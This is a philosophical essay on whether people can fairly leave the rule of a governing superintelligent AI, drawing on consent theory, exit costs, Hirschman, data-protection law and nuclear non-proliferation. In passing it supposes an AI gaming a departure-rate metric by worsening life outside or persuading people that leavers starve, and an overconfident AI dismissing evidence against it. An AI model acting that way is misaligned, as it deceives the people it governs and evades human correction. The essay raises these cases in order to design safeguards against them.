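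Rost does not discuss individual exit. The powers to override the AI and renew its mandate belong to human institutions collectively, so someone who objects must persuade enough other people to agree with her. This is a significant gap because consent could help with one of the two failures that Rost thinks need new theory, namely that people could not understand the AI's reasons. Like a patient who agrees to an operation whose details she cannot follow, a person might authorize an AI she does not understand if she knows what powers she is giving it, for how long, and how to take them back. Consent from people who could have refused matters more when the AI can't justify its decisions in terms they understand.

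A fair procedure might replace individual consent, so that a worldwide vote won by the solid majority Häggström asks for would give the AI authority over the minority too. Locke would have objected that the world's eight billion people have not joined a single community. He thought a majority can bind the members of a community because each of them first agreed to join it. Democratic theorists today often don't require that agreement. Thomas Christiano, whom Rost discusses, bases democratic authority on treating people as equals in ways they can recognize.

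A vote in which every person counted equally would meet that standard, and it seems to me a better reason for the losers to comply than the fact that they haven't moved away. The vote would have to be repeated, and the AI would have to step down if it lost. Rost's worry also applies again after the first vote, because people may be unable to tell whether the AI still treats them as equals.

Supporters of CEV can also reply that everyone would agree to the AI's rule if they were wiser and better informed. The philosopher Jean Hampton criticized political theories that rely on hypothetical consent, and suggested that they imply a Platonic conception of authority, in which the wise and virtuous rule. What a person would agree to may be excellent evidence of what is good for her, but she has not agreed to it. Even if my neighbour would sell me her overgrown field after thinking it over properly,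 I may not plant potatoes in it unless she agrees.

Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what the patient would probably want because they can't ask, and they stop if the patient wakes up and refuses, whereas the AI can ask the people it would govern. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of people who leave, since they are part of humanity. If the agreement of people's wiser selves were enough to give it authority, it would, oddly, have the same authority over those who had left as over those who stayed.

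## If leaving costs too much to prove consent, what is the right still good for?

A right to leave that fails to show consent could still provide refuge or put pressure on the ruler. If leaving a governing AI's territory is so ruinous that only four people in a thousand do it, their neighbours' staying is poor evidence of consent. But the four did get away, and if they found the AI's rule intolerable, that may be all they wanted from the right. The right could also help people who never use it, if the AI governs better because they might leave.

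### Free to leave at any price

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas sets very few conditions on a right to leave. In his 2003 book *The Liberal Archipelago*, he argues that people should be free to form whatever groups they like, including intolerant ones. *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) explains how he applies this to religious groups that keep women at home. A state that forced such a group to change would make its members act against their consciences. A woman who rejects the group's rules is still free, in his view, as long as nobody stops her from leaving. Kukathas grants that she may lose a great deal by leaving, but writes that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom."

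A person can plausibly remain free to leave even when leaving means giving up more. An employer who doubles a woman's pay gives her more to lose by resigning, but she is as free to resign as before. Similarly, an AI that discovers a better medicine gives people more to lose by leaving, but it closes no border. Olsaretti could agree with Kukathas that Daisy, who would die crossing the desert, is free to leave Desert City. They would disagree only if Kukathas used that freedom to show that Daisy stays voluntarily.

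Kukathas's reason for protecting exit also applies to people who object to CEV. He wants to respect people's consciences as they are now, without first improving them, and he thinks a mistaken conscience still binds the person who has it. Even if the AI is right that a woman would welcome its rule after a century of reflection, she would be acting against her conscience by staying today. The reviewer in Mises Review objects that people can do evil out of conscience. That is a good reason to stop someone who leaves because she feels morally bound to make a plague, but it doesn't justify stopping someone who leaves because she believes she should grow old.

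However, Kukathas was thinking of people who leave a small group for a larger society. In his 1992 essay *Are There Any Cultural Rights?*, he wrote that a substantial freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to people who want to join it. A woman who leaves a strict sect can usually find a hospital and a job in the nearest city. Someone who leaves a governing AI instead moves from a society with nearly everything to a settlement that may have very little.

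### Being able to use the right

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that a right to leave doesn't protect people who cannot realistically use it. In many of the groups Kukathas would leave alone, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger, and grow up expecting to obey. The women who most need to leave are therefore often the least able to, and some can hardly imagine leaving.

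Another political theorist, Jacob Levy, replied that countless gay men and lesbians have left groups in which lives like theirs were supposedly unthinkable. James Schwartz, for example, lost his family and friends when he left his Amish community. Such cases show that people can leave despite terrible losses, but not how many others wanted to leave and couldn't.

Even some who share Kukathas's concern for conscience think a right to leave is not enough. Baccarini and Perhat argue in *Living According to Conscience* that people need the capability to leave as well as a right not to be coerced when they try. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) agrees with Kukathas that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal groups, but thinks exit should be a real option, even if it is costly and difficult.

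Under an AI, people could lose the ability to leave without anyone intending it. If machines do all the farming and surgery for three generations, nobody will know how to grow food or remove an appendix without them. People who asked to leave would be legally free to go but wouldn't know how to survive. An AI that took people's need for refuge seriously would keep those skills alive among those who stay, or at least teach them to anyone preparing to leave.

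The right to leave can still give people refuge if they can live well enough outside, even if they could have lived much better inside. A farming village might be an adequate refuge for a healthy woman who wants to live by her religion, but not for a man who needs the AI's medicine to survive the month.

Some refuges may be unpleasant for their own members. Kukathas (2018), in *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity*, argues for tolerating people who care nothing for liberty, even if they threaten to undermine it. An AI that followed this advice would let leavers found a strict theocracy, though whether they may raise children there is a harder problem. Adults who came to hate the theocracy would need a way out, and the AI's society might be the only place that could take them. A right to return would give them somewhere to go, as a nearby city does for a woman leaving a sect.

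### Which losses are wrongs?

Brian Barry, a critic of Kukathas, thought that some costs of leaving a group are wrongs and that others are not for anyone to prevent. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he divided them into three classes. Intrinsic costs come from a person's own beliefs about what she has lost. An excommunicated Catholic may think she is going to hell, and no government can reassure her. Associative costs arise when other people freely decide to cut ties with her, as when parents stop speaking to a son who has left their church. A government could prevent this only by forcing people to associate, so Barry thought it usually shouldn't try. External costs are the ones a group has no right to impose, such as violence or taking away someone's livelihood.

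Any of the main losses from leaving a governing AI could fall into any of these classes, depending on how it comes about.

| Loss | Intrinsic cost | Associative cost | External cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | She believes that only a body in the AI's care is truly healthy | Doctors who stay decline to move to her settlement | The AI stops leavers from making treatments or buying them from willing sellers |
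| Abundance | She misses being part of the AI's great projects | Stayers would rather not trade with her | The AI takes her savings or forbids stayers to trade with her |
| Protection | She no longer feels that something wiser is watching over her | Friends with useful skills stay behind | The AI exposes leavers to weapons or diseases that its own technology made possible |

The table leaves out the most important case, in which the AI stops giving medical treatment to people who leave. This cost is not intrinsic, because a tumour does not depend on what the patient believes. It resembles an associative cost, since groups normally stop giving the benefits of membership to people who leave. Barry thought a group could expel someone but go no further.

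But Barry allowed groups to expel people because the state would still protect them. A man expelled from his church can still go to a public hospital and call the police. A governing AI is both the group a person is leaving and the authority that would normally protect him from that group, so if he is expelled he can lose both at once. Associative costs, such as parents refusing to see their son, are tolerated because forcing the parents to see him would violate their interest in choosing whom to see. It's doubtful that an AI acting for humanity has a comparable interest in avoiding a patient.

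Barry described external costs as excessive and gratuitous, and counted health and safety among everyone's interests. By this standard, withholding a cheap cure for a fatal disease looks like an external cost, because the leaver loses her life and the stayers gain almost nothing. It is less clear that the AI would wrong her by withholding an expensive treatment that would extend her life from 700 years to 800. Levy thought groups may legitimately impose some external costs, and a ban on building a rival superintelligence could be one of them.

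Barry's view of boycotts suggests how a break could happen more fairly. He thought members of a group might eventually stop buying from someone who had left, but should not ruin him at once unless they compensated him. Stayers could similarly keep trading with a new settlement for some years while it found other ways to support itself. This would work for abundance but not for all medicine, since a patient who still needs the drug when the supply ends has only had her death postponed. (Whether stayers must go further and pay people to leave is a separate question.)

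### Being left alone

A settlement with good land and a working hospital would still be a poor refuge if the AI kept interfering with it. The AI could do this even if it had no wishes of its own about the people who left, because it acts on the wishes of those who stayed, and some of those wishes will be about the leavers. For example, a mother may want her son brought home, or a preacher may want the leavers to suffer for going.

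Thomas Cederborg describes an extreme form of this danger in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a LessWrong post. He considers a version of CEV in which an imaginary parliament decides what the AI will do. Each person has a delegate who represents her perfectly. The delegates negotiate and then vote. They must negotiate as if a lottery would pick the winning option, with each option's chance depending on how many votes it gets, although the AI never holds this lottery.

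Suppose a tiny number of voters are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else punished as heretics. Their delegates plan to vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise. The other delegates must take this risk seriously, so they offer a deal in which everyone votes for a lesser punishment. The fanatics accept because they prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of a worse one.

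A short calculation shows how bad the lesser punishment can be. Suppose the heretics value their preferred outcome at 0, the lesser punishment at −*L* and the worst punishment at −*M*, and let *p* be the fanatics' share of the votes. Without a deal, the heretics' expected value is −*pM*, so they do better by agreeing to the lesser punishment whenever *L* < *pM*. If one voter in a million is a fanatic, they will agree to anything less than a millionth as bad as the worst punishment the AI can devise. A superintelligence could presumably devise a punishment so terrible that one a millionth as bad would still be atrocious.

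Dropping the imaginary lottery would remove this threat, but as Cederborg notes, any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, and leavers are likely to be a small minority.

Cederborg proposes limiting which wishes count. In his example, the AI would ignore any preference about a man called Steve unless it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone else. The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve would then carry no weight, so Steve's delegate would have no reason to bargain with them. Cederborg concludes that any AI that simply does what a group wants is dangerous to the group's members, because no individual has meaningful influence over the preferences that concern them.

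The thought experiment is a convincing objection to the parliamentary design, and Arbital's article on CEV now has a note accepting the point. The general conclusion is less secure. A supporter of CEV could reply that humanity's extrapolated volition might set boundaries within which each person's own wishes count for most, much as property and national borders work now. Cederborg would not want to depend on that, because a group that decides where Steve's boundaries are can also move them, and Steve is only one voter among billions.

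His rule would need changes to protect leavers. As stated, it covers only the people whose wishes the AI follows. If leaving removed someone from that group, she would lose her protection when she most needed it. The AI would have to stop governing leavers but still let them veto other people's wishes about them.

The exception for well-being is a bigger problem. Most stayers will not hate the people who leave, but many will worry about them. A mother who wants her son to have the rejuvenation treatment is concerned for his well-being, so under Cederborg's rule the AI may count her wish even if her son left to avoid the treatment. The AI should have to get approval from the person who left before it acts on such a wish. That approval should be actual, not hypothetical, because the AI could always claim that a wiser version of the person would have said yes.

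Some of the stayers' wishes could ruin leavers without being about them. Stayers might want a reservoir in a valley where leavers live, and the rule as stated does not mention side effects. The stayers' wish not to die in an AI catastrophe is also about themselves, so the rule would let the AI act on it by banning rival superintelligences. Leavers therefore also need ordinary protections for their land and water, and a limit on what the AI may do to enforce the ban.

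### Why losing people worries a ruler

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how losing customers can make a business improve. When a product gets worse, some customers stop buying it, which he called exit, and others complain, which he called voice. Managers see revenue fall and try to find out what went wrong. For this to work, enough customers must leave to alarm the managers, but not so many that the firm goes bankrupt before it can improve.

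States can respond in a similar way, since people who emigrate take their taxes and labour with them. The political theorist Mark Warren argued in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011) that democratic theory has paid too little attention to this power. On his view, exit can make voice more effective, because a person ignored in meetings may still be able to leave, and leaders who fear losing her have a reason to start listening.

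How much power the right to leave gives someone depends on who would lose more if she left. Okin used Hirschman's ideas in her 1989 book *Justice, Gender, and the Family* to explain why wives often have less say in a marriage. If divorce would leave a wife poor and her husband comfortable, he has less reason to take her complaints seriously. On Bostrom's undiscounted figures, a typical leaver would give up 1,360 years of life, while a superintelligence that runs its own farms and factories might lose nothing.

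Hirschman's own example of the Nigerian railways comes close to this. The railways faced strong competition from lorries, even for peanuts carried hundreds of miles, but did not improve. Public money covered their losses, so losing customers didn't worry the managers much. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would have complained most forcefully if they had been unable to leave.

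*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that much of society could become like those railways. It argues that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI does the work, that need weakens. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as an oil-rich state can often ignore its own.

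They describe a gradual change involving many AI systems, with no single superintelligence in charge, and their argument is about human influence in general rather than leaving. But a governing AI that didn't depend on people would be an extreme case of what they fear. If a third of the population left, it would have fewer people to feed and house, which might even make governing easier.

Human overseers might still need the stayers' support, for example if they had to win a vote to keep the AI in power. But exit could make the overseers' position safer. Suppose again that 400 people in 1,000 object to the AI's rule and 350 of them leave. Before the departures, the objectors needed to persuade 101 others for a majority. Afterwards, the 50 who remain must persuade 276. Hirschman noticed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile, presumably because they understood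 that this weakened the opposition at home. Letting leavers keep their vote for some years would reduce the problem, though stayers could fairly complain about being outvoted by people who no longer have to live with the result.

Exit does not always weaken opposition at home. In 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary while crowds protested in Leipzig, some of them chanting that they were staying. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman argued that exit and voice had strengthened each other in that case. But the East German state depended on its workers, and it had built the Berlin Wall after earlier losses to stop more of them from leaving. A ruler's need for people can therefore be a reason to trap them as well as a reason to treat them well.

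### An AI that cares who leaves

The best reply is that an AI can pay attention to people without needing them, just as a good doctor who loses patients wonders what she did wrong even if she still has plenty of others. The AI's makers could design it to treat departures as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want.

This evidence is weaker when leaving means giving up so much, but it is still useful. Suppose one person in a thousand normally leaves each year, which is eight million people out of eight billion. If a new policy raises the rate by a tenth, another 800,000 will leave. If people decided independently, chance alone would change the total by only a few thousand, so the AI could easily detect the increase. The AI would find it much harder to tell whether eight million was already a worrying number, because nobody knows how many people would leave an AI that governed well.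 Changes over time and differences between places with different policies would therefore be more informative than the total.

The people who leave will also be unrepresentative, since they will mostly be those who care little about a longer life or object very strongly to the AI. The AI would therefore need to ask the people who stay what they think too, though those who leave may answer more frankly if they trust it not to interfere with them.

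The design could go badly wrong if the makers reward the AI for keeping departures low. The AI could then improve its score by governing better, but also by making life outside worse or persuading people that leavers starve, and the last two might be easier. The AI should treat departures as evidence of how well it is governing, without trying to reduce their number.

Even an AI that treats departures purely as evidence might explain them away. Suppose it is 99.99 percent sure that it understands human wishes, then sees a pattern of departures that is ten times as likely if it misunderstands them. It should still be about 99.9 percent sure. An AI that confident may conclude that the leavers are confused and that their wiser selves would have stayed. If its confidence is mistaken, it cannot be the only judge of the evidence. People outside its control would need to see the departure figures,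 interview leavers themselves, and have the power to suspend a policy while they investigate.

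## Can people have the benefits without being governed?

People would give up much less by leaving a governing AI if they could take its benefits with them. They could not take the friends who stay behind, but they might be able to take a rejuvenation treatment. Unbundling means supplying the AI's benefits to people who do not accept its rule. How far this can go differs between medicine, protection and abundance.

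### What a supplier can withhold

Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can withhold it from people who don't meet the supplier's terms. A cinema seat is excludable because the usher can turn away anyone without a ticket. A good is non-excludable if supplying it to some people means supplying it to others too, or if excluding others would cost too much. The usual example is a lighthouse, whose beam reaches every passing ship. Technology can change which goods are excludable. For example, anyone with an aerial could watch television until broadcasters learned to scramble the signal.

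An AI can use a benefit to make people obey only if it can withhold that benefit from those who leave. But it doesn't have to withhold the benefit, and it might be able to provide it to people without governing them.

The technology makes obedience necessary if a benefit would fail, or endanger other people, without some authority over the recipient. If the benefit would work just as well without that authority, the provider has chosen to require obedience. A dentist has to tell a patient to keep still because drilling would be unsafe otherwise, but he is making a choice if he treats only patients who promise to vote for his brother.

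Relationships that people are forced into usually give the other party only narrow authority. A dentist, for example, has authority over a patient's mouth for half an hour. Supporters of government by a superintelligent AI would likewise need to show how much obedience each benefit requires.

### Medicine

The AI could easily withhold a drug by keeping the formula secret and treating only the people it governs. It could also easily give the drug to people who have left, because a finished cure works whether or not the AI governs the patient. The smallpox vaccine that the Soviet Union donated during the Cold War, for example, worked in countries it did not govern. If rejuvenation is a course of injections, a nurse in a leavers' settlement could give them by following a printed leaflet. Apart from transport, treating people who have left would cost no more than if they had stayed.

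Some treatments might need regular adjustment. Suppose rejuvenation depends on tiny machines in the blood, and every week the AI must read a patient's measurements and send the machines new instructions. That would give the AI a lot of power over her. A hospital that monitors a pacemaker remotely has a little of the same power, but it doesn't decide where the patient lives or what she may build. She could agree to the adjustments and end the agreement by ending the treatment. She would still have reason to want local doctors to control the machines, because whoever adjusts them can also threaten to stop.

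Other treatments could harm people besides the patient. Tuberculosis patients who stop their drugs early can develop drug-resistant infections and pass them on, so health workers in many countries watch patients swallow their pills. An AI offering such a drug could reasonably insist on the same supervision, but it would have no medical reason to demand obedience about anything else.

Leavers who receive only finished doses of a rejuvenating virus depend on the next shipment, and the AI could attach new conditions to it. They could make their own doses if they had the formula and a factory, but a factory that can print a rejuvenating virus may also be able to print a lethal one. As a possible compromise, leavers could keep thirty years' supply in their own warehouse, which would give them that long to respond to a new condition.

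### Protection

Protection from an engineered pandemic is largely non-excludable. If the AI detects a new virus in Jakarta and stops it within a week, the virus never reaches the people who left, regardless of what they agreed to. The AI could deprive them of this protection only by failing to stop the outbreak or by deliberately letting the disease reach them.

Defence against an armed attack is easier to withhold. The AI could shoot down drones heading for its own cities and ignore those heading for a settlement. But it could defend the settlement without governing it, just as the United States has promised to defend Japan. The AI would need permission to operate in the settlement's airspace, and perhaps to keep some equipment on its land.

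How much the AI must know about leavers depends on where a danger starts. It needs nothing from them, or at most samples of their sewage, to stop a virus that comes from elsewhere. But if somebody in the settlement is making the virus, the AI must find out about the laboratory and may have to enter it.

That kind of inspection protects leavers too, but it mainly protects everyone else, so it is misleading to describe it as something leavers accept in return for protection. They could not avoid it by declining protection, just as a driver cannot avoid the speed limit by promising never to call an ambulance. Like the ban on rival superintelligences, it is justified by the danger to others, and that justification would be equally strong if the AI gave leavers nothing.

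How much monitoring is needed is still open to dispute. Makers of DNA-printing machines could build them to reject the sequences of known pathogens, and inspectors could count the machines. Sewage samples can reveal an outbreak without revealing who is ill. Cameras in every kitchen would catch more, but the technology makes them necessary only if these milder methods would miss too much. Leavers would struggle to check what the AI told them about how much the milder methods miss, but they could at least ask for human inspectors, some of them leavers, who see whatever the AI sees.

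### Abundance

The AI's wealth would consist partly of designs and partly of physical things. Leavers can copy the plans for a better battery without taking anything from stayers, but two people can't use the same field or the same megawatt. People can be kept from using either kind of wealth, though designs can be withheld only until someone leaks them. A leaver who has the designs for a factory but no steel, electricity or land is not much richer than before.

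Energy might be the easiest of these to secure. Suppose a million people leave and each uses an average of 10 kilowatts, including heating, transport and industry, which is slightly more than Americans use now. Together they would need 10 gigawatts. Solar farms averaging 5 watts per square metre of land could supply that from 2,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the 18,600 square kilometres that would be the group's equal share of the world's land. The leavers could then do without the AI's power stations, though somebody would still have to sell or give them the panels.

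Machines may therefore be the bottleneck. After delivering a machine, the supplier needs no further authority over its owner, though he can build some in. Farmers have complained for years that tractor makers such as John Deere use software locks to make them take repairs to authorized dealers. A harvesting robot that shuts down when its owner renounces the AI's rule would have a similar lock. The supplier would be choosing to tie the robot to the AI's rule, because the robot would harvest just as well without the lock. Machines for making advanced chips are different, since leavers could use the chips to build another superintelligence.

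Someone who stays in her house but refuses the AI's rule will also need to share some systems with her neighbours. If the AI directs traffic so precisely that cars cross junctions at full speed, she can't drive through one on her own judgement. She has to follow the AI's traffic rules to use the road, but she doesn't have to follow its other rules.

| Benefit | Can the AI withhold it? | Authority needed to supply it |
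|---|---|---|
| A finished cure | Yes | None, unless misuse harms others |
| A treatment that needs constant adjustment | Yes | Over the treatment, for as long as it lasts |
| Protection from a pandemic that starts elsewhere | Hardly | None, or sampling for disease |
| Protection from a plague made by leavers | Hardly | Inspection of dangerous equipment |
| Defence against armed attack | Yes | Permission to operate locally |
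| Designs | Until somebody copies them | None, unless the design is dangerous |
| Land, energy and ordinary machines | Yes | None |

None of the benefits in these rows requires general obedience. An AI that demanded obedience in exchange for any of them would be choosing to link the two, and courts and regulators have often had to judge links of that kind.

### When a condition becomes compulsion

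In 1984 the United States Congress wanted every state to have a drinking age of 21. It told the secretary of transportation to withhold some highway money from states with a lower age, rather than imposing the age directly. South Dakota, where people could buy weak beer at 19, sued and lost. The political scientist John Dinan explains in *South Dakota v. Dole* that the Supreme Court set several requirements for conditions on federal money, including that the incentive must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion".

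According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)*, South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of its federal highway funds, and the Court did not suggest what percentage would be too much. The sum was less than half of one percent of the state's budget.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that a condition on federal funding went too far. Congress had expanded Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could lose its existing Medicaid money as well. That money made up over 10 percent of a typical state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) points out that he declined to say how large a threatened loss must be before a condition goes too far.

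By that measure, the AI's condition looks extreme. On Bostrom's figures, a typical leaver gives up 97 percent of her expected life without discounting, or 44 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent. But Roberts did not rely on the size of the loss alone. In a passage excerpted by the UNC School of Government, he contrasted withholding new money from unwilling states with threatening the money they already had. The majority's remedy followed the same distinction. According to Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the majority let the expansion proceed but stopped Congress from taking all Medicaid funds from states that declined it.

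This is close to Nozick's baseline, the expected course of events. A new longevity treatment is like the new money, which Congress could still offer on its own terms, while one the AI has long given away is like the existing money.

Another test is whether the condition is related to the benefit. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in *Dole* because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building roads. She wrote that a Congress that pays for a highway "is entitled to insist that the highway be a safe one", but may not use the money to change unrelated parts of a state's life (National Constitution Center, *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)*). The majority thought the connection was close enough because young people were driving home drunk. A governing AI that offered a cancer drug only to people who obeyed it about everything would struggle to meet even the majority's looser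 standard.

These cases concern states, which have a constitutional claim to govern themselves and can raise their own taxes. South Dakota could have taxed its residents to replace the highway money, but a person with cancer has no similar way to replace a drug that only the AI can make. The budget shares may therefore make the AI's condition look milder than it is.

### Consent or pay

European data protection law comes closer to an individual's position. Under Article 7(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone deciding whether consent is freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a provider makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. For example, a shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but not her browsing history.

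In November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its users in the European Union a choice between paying a monthly subscription and letting the company combine their personal data to target advertisements at them. The following April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) that large platforms will in most cases be unable to obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options.

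The EDPB said that people may have no practical way to refuse to use Facebook, because their friends are on it or a parents' group uses it to plan children's activities. It also said that a company cannot rely on a similar service run by someone else as the alternative, since a user's freedom would then depend on what other companies happened to offer. Following a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it held that the company itself must offer an equivalent version without the data processing the service doesn't need, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

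The EDPB's account of "equivalent" separates forced ties from chosen ones. The alternative version of a service is allowed to be worse in ways that follow directly from not using the data, such as showing less relevant advertisements, but the company may not remove other features to make it unattractive. For an AI, this would mean that a patient who refuses to share her bodily measurements might receive a less exact dose, because the AI knows less about her. But if she refuses only to be governed by the AI, her dose should be as exact as anyone else's.

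This would protect leavers better than *NFIB* does, because it also covers new services. But the EDPB was especially wary of platforms that attract people with a free service and introduce the choice once they rely on it. Roberts agrees on that point, and both views would count against an AI that gave away its medicine for thirty years and then introduced the choice.

The European Commission fined Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). *Meta changes to ‘pay-or-consent’ user flow must remove all dark patterns*, a statement by the European consumer organization BEUC, explains that this law borrows the GDPR's idea of free consent and requires a less personalized but equivalent alternative. The breach lasted from March 2024, when the obligations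 took effect, until Meta changed its advertising model that November (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

The dispute continued after the fine. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that users would get a new free option from January 2026, which would select advertisements using what they looked at during that session and basic facts such as age, sex and location. In March 2026, BEUC's *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups’ analysis* (2026) objected that the wording and design of the choice still steered people towards full personalization. Crofts's *Meta’s refined ‘pay or consent’ model still falls short* (2026) noted that the Commission was still examining the changes at that point.

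Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising revenue grew by 18 percent in Europe in the third quarter, compared with 33 percent in the United States and Canada. An analyst quoted in the article thinks the new option, which Meta estimates uses 90 percent less data, contributed to the gap, though other causes could have too. Meta's appeal against the fine was still open in July, and as of October 2026 neither Meta nor the Commission had published how many people chose the option.

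Unbundling was therefore technically possible, but Meta had a commercial reason to avoid it. Getting users a free alternative took more than two years and a regulator that could fine the company, and people still disagree about whether that alternative is good enough. Nobody could fine a superintelligence, so its makers would have to build a rule against chosen ties into its design before it took power.

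### Giving up the benefit and the duty together

Another way to treat an objector fairly is to excuse her from a duty if she gives up the benefit that goes with it. The Amish, a Christian group who live largely apart from modern society, believe the church should care for the old and sick, so many refused to pay into Social Security, the American public pension system. In 1961 tax agents seized three plough horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, and sold them to cover what he owed.

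In 1965 Congress let self-employed members of such groups apply for an exemption. An applicant must belong to a recognized sect that opposes insurance, has existed since at least the end of 1950, and provides for its own dependent members. He must also waive his Social Security and Medicare benefits. If he later leaves the sect, the exemption ends, and he pays the tax and can earn benefits like anyone else.

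Edwin Lee, an Amish carpenter who employed other Amish men, asked the Supreme Court to excuse him from the employer's share of the Social Security tax. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Court unanimously refused to extend the exemption to him, partly because the tax system could not work if every religious group could challenge the taxes it disliked. In 1988, Congress extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers.

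Exempting people from Social Security taxes if they give up the benefits seems fair largely because the taxes pay for the benefits. Someone who opts out of both leaves others little or no shortfall to cover. A governing AI could apply the same principle to a scheme in which stayers pay for one another's care, but it could not easily use the principle to justify requiring obedience in exchange for medicine, because a patient's obedience doesn't help produce the medicine.

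The conditions would also exclude many of the people who might want to leave. A lone objector, or a group that formed last year because of the AI, could not qualify under a rule written for sects that existed in 1950. Congress had reasons to be strict, because a looser rule would have attracted people who only wanted to avoid the tax. An AI that could tell sincere objectors from tax-dodgers would have less need for such a rule, but objectors might not want the AI to judge their sincerity.

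The Amish exemption is also partial. An exempt farmer must still pay income tax and obey the criminal law, but does not have to move. For someone who objects to only part of the AI's rule, a set of such exemptions could be much better than emigration.

### Technology that comes with inspectors

With nuclear technology, the tie between having the benefits and being governed is partly unavoidable. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge.

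Much of this bargain follows from physics. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and reactors produce plutonium as they run. A supplier who cares about other people's safety therefore has to stay involved after delivering the equipment. But the inspectors have authority over the nuclear material. They don't choose a country's government, run its schools or set its taxes.

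An AI could supply its more dangerous technologies on similar terms. Leavers might receive a machine that prints vaccines if inspectors could check what else it printed, and ordinary machines without inspection. The treaty also separates supply from inspection, since the states that sell reactors do not inspect them. This separation is useful because an AI that did both could invent a violation whenever it wanted to stop supplying.

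The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has well-known weaknesses as a model. Five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them, though they must pursue negotiations on disarmament, and many other states resent how little has come of this. People who stay and people who leave would be even less equal, since the AI would keep the capability that leavers renounce. The treaty also lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI that feared extinction would be very unlikely to grant leavers such a clause. Without one, the agreement would bind them more tightly than the treaty binds any state.

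Suppliers have also made exceptions when it suited them. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with it, for political and commercial reasons. This suggests that even when there is a good technical reason to tie access to rules, the tie can become partly a matter of choice.

### Would leavers be free riding?

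Someone who stays may ask why she should obey the AI when her cousin in the settlement receives the same medicine and obeys nobody. She may see this as free riding, which means taking a benefit that others produce without doing one's share. If enough people free ride, the benefit can disappear.

Vaccination shows when this is a real danger. Suppose each person with a disease would infect four others if nobody were immune. The outbreak shrinks once more than three quarters of people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. If one person in 8,000 refuses the vaccine and the refusers are scattered, the rest are still safe. If 30 percent refuse, each case infects an average of 1.2 others, and the outbreak grows. If the refusers all live in one settlement, an outbreak can grow there even when they are few.

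The free-riding objection is right here, because the protection comes from people's cooperation. The AI could reasonably require leavers to be vaccinated before visiting a crowded city. Most of the AI's other benefits would not depend on cooperation in this way, so the cousin's refusal to obey would not reduce the supply of medicine.

The complaint might be about fairness instead of supply. Nozick doubted that people can put others in their debt just by providing something pleasant. He imagined neighbours who take turns running a public address system that broadcasts music and stories, and denied that someone who has enjoyed listening must give up a day to run it when his turn comes. His argument answers the objection about protection, which leavers receive without asking and can't be excluded from. It is less convincing about medicine, which they would have to ask for.

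Leavers who ask for medicine could contribute money, goods or work in return, instead of obedience. Similarly, most Swiss men who do neither military nor civilian service pay an extra tax of 3 percent of their income. The stayer could still complain that obedience is a heavier burden than a fee. If she is right, and the obedience isn't needed to produce anything, she should direct her complaint at the AI rather than her cousin.

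Even if everyone could have the benefits without being governed, people would still have reasons to stay under an AI that governed well, since courts, roads and help with quarrels are worth having. This is a response to supporters of the AI who may worry that nobody would stay.

### Technology without supervision

A more serious objection is that some of what leavers receive could kill a lot of people. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the promise that it would be used peacefully, but had no adequate means of enforcing that promise. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

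Even if each group of leavers is very careful, the risks add up. Suppose 1,000 settlements each have a laboratory that could make a plague, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing one each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one plague escapes is about 10 percent in the first year and 63 percent over ten years. Persuading every settlement to halve its risk would still leave a ten-year chance of about 39 percent. The AI should not hand over equipment this dangerous without some supervision.

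The same calculation gives no reason to withhold a finished cancer drug, since a thousand settlements with harmless pills are as safe as one. Because the objection applies only to some technologies, the AI would need to sort them, and it might err towards calling them all dangerous. A supplier can often avoid the risk by handing over the product instead of the means of making it. This makes leavers less dangerous to their neighbours but more dependent on the supplier, so there is good reason to give them large stockpiles.

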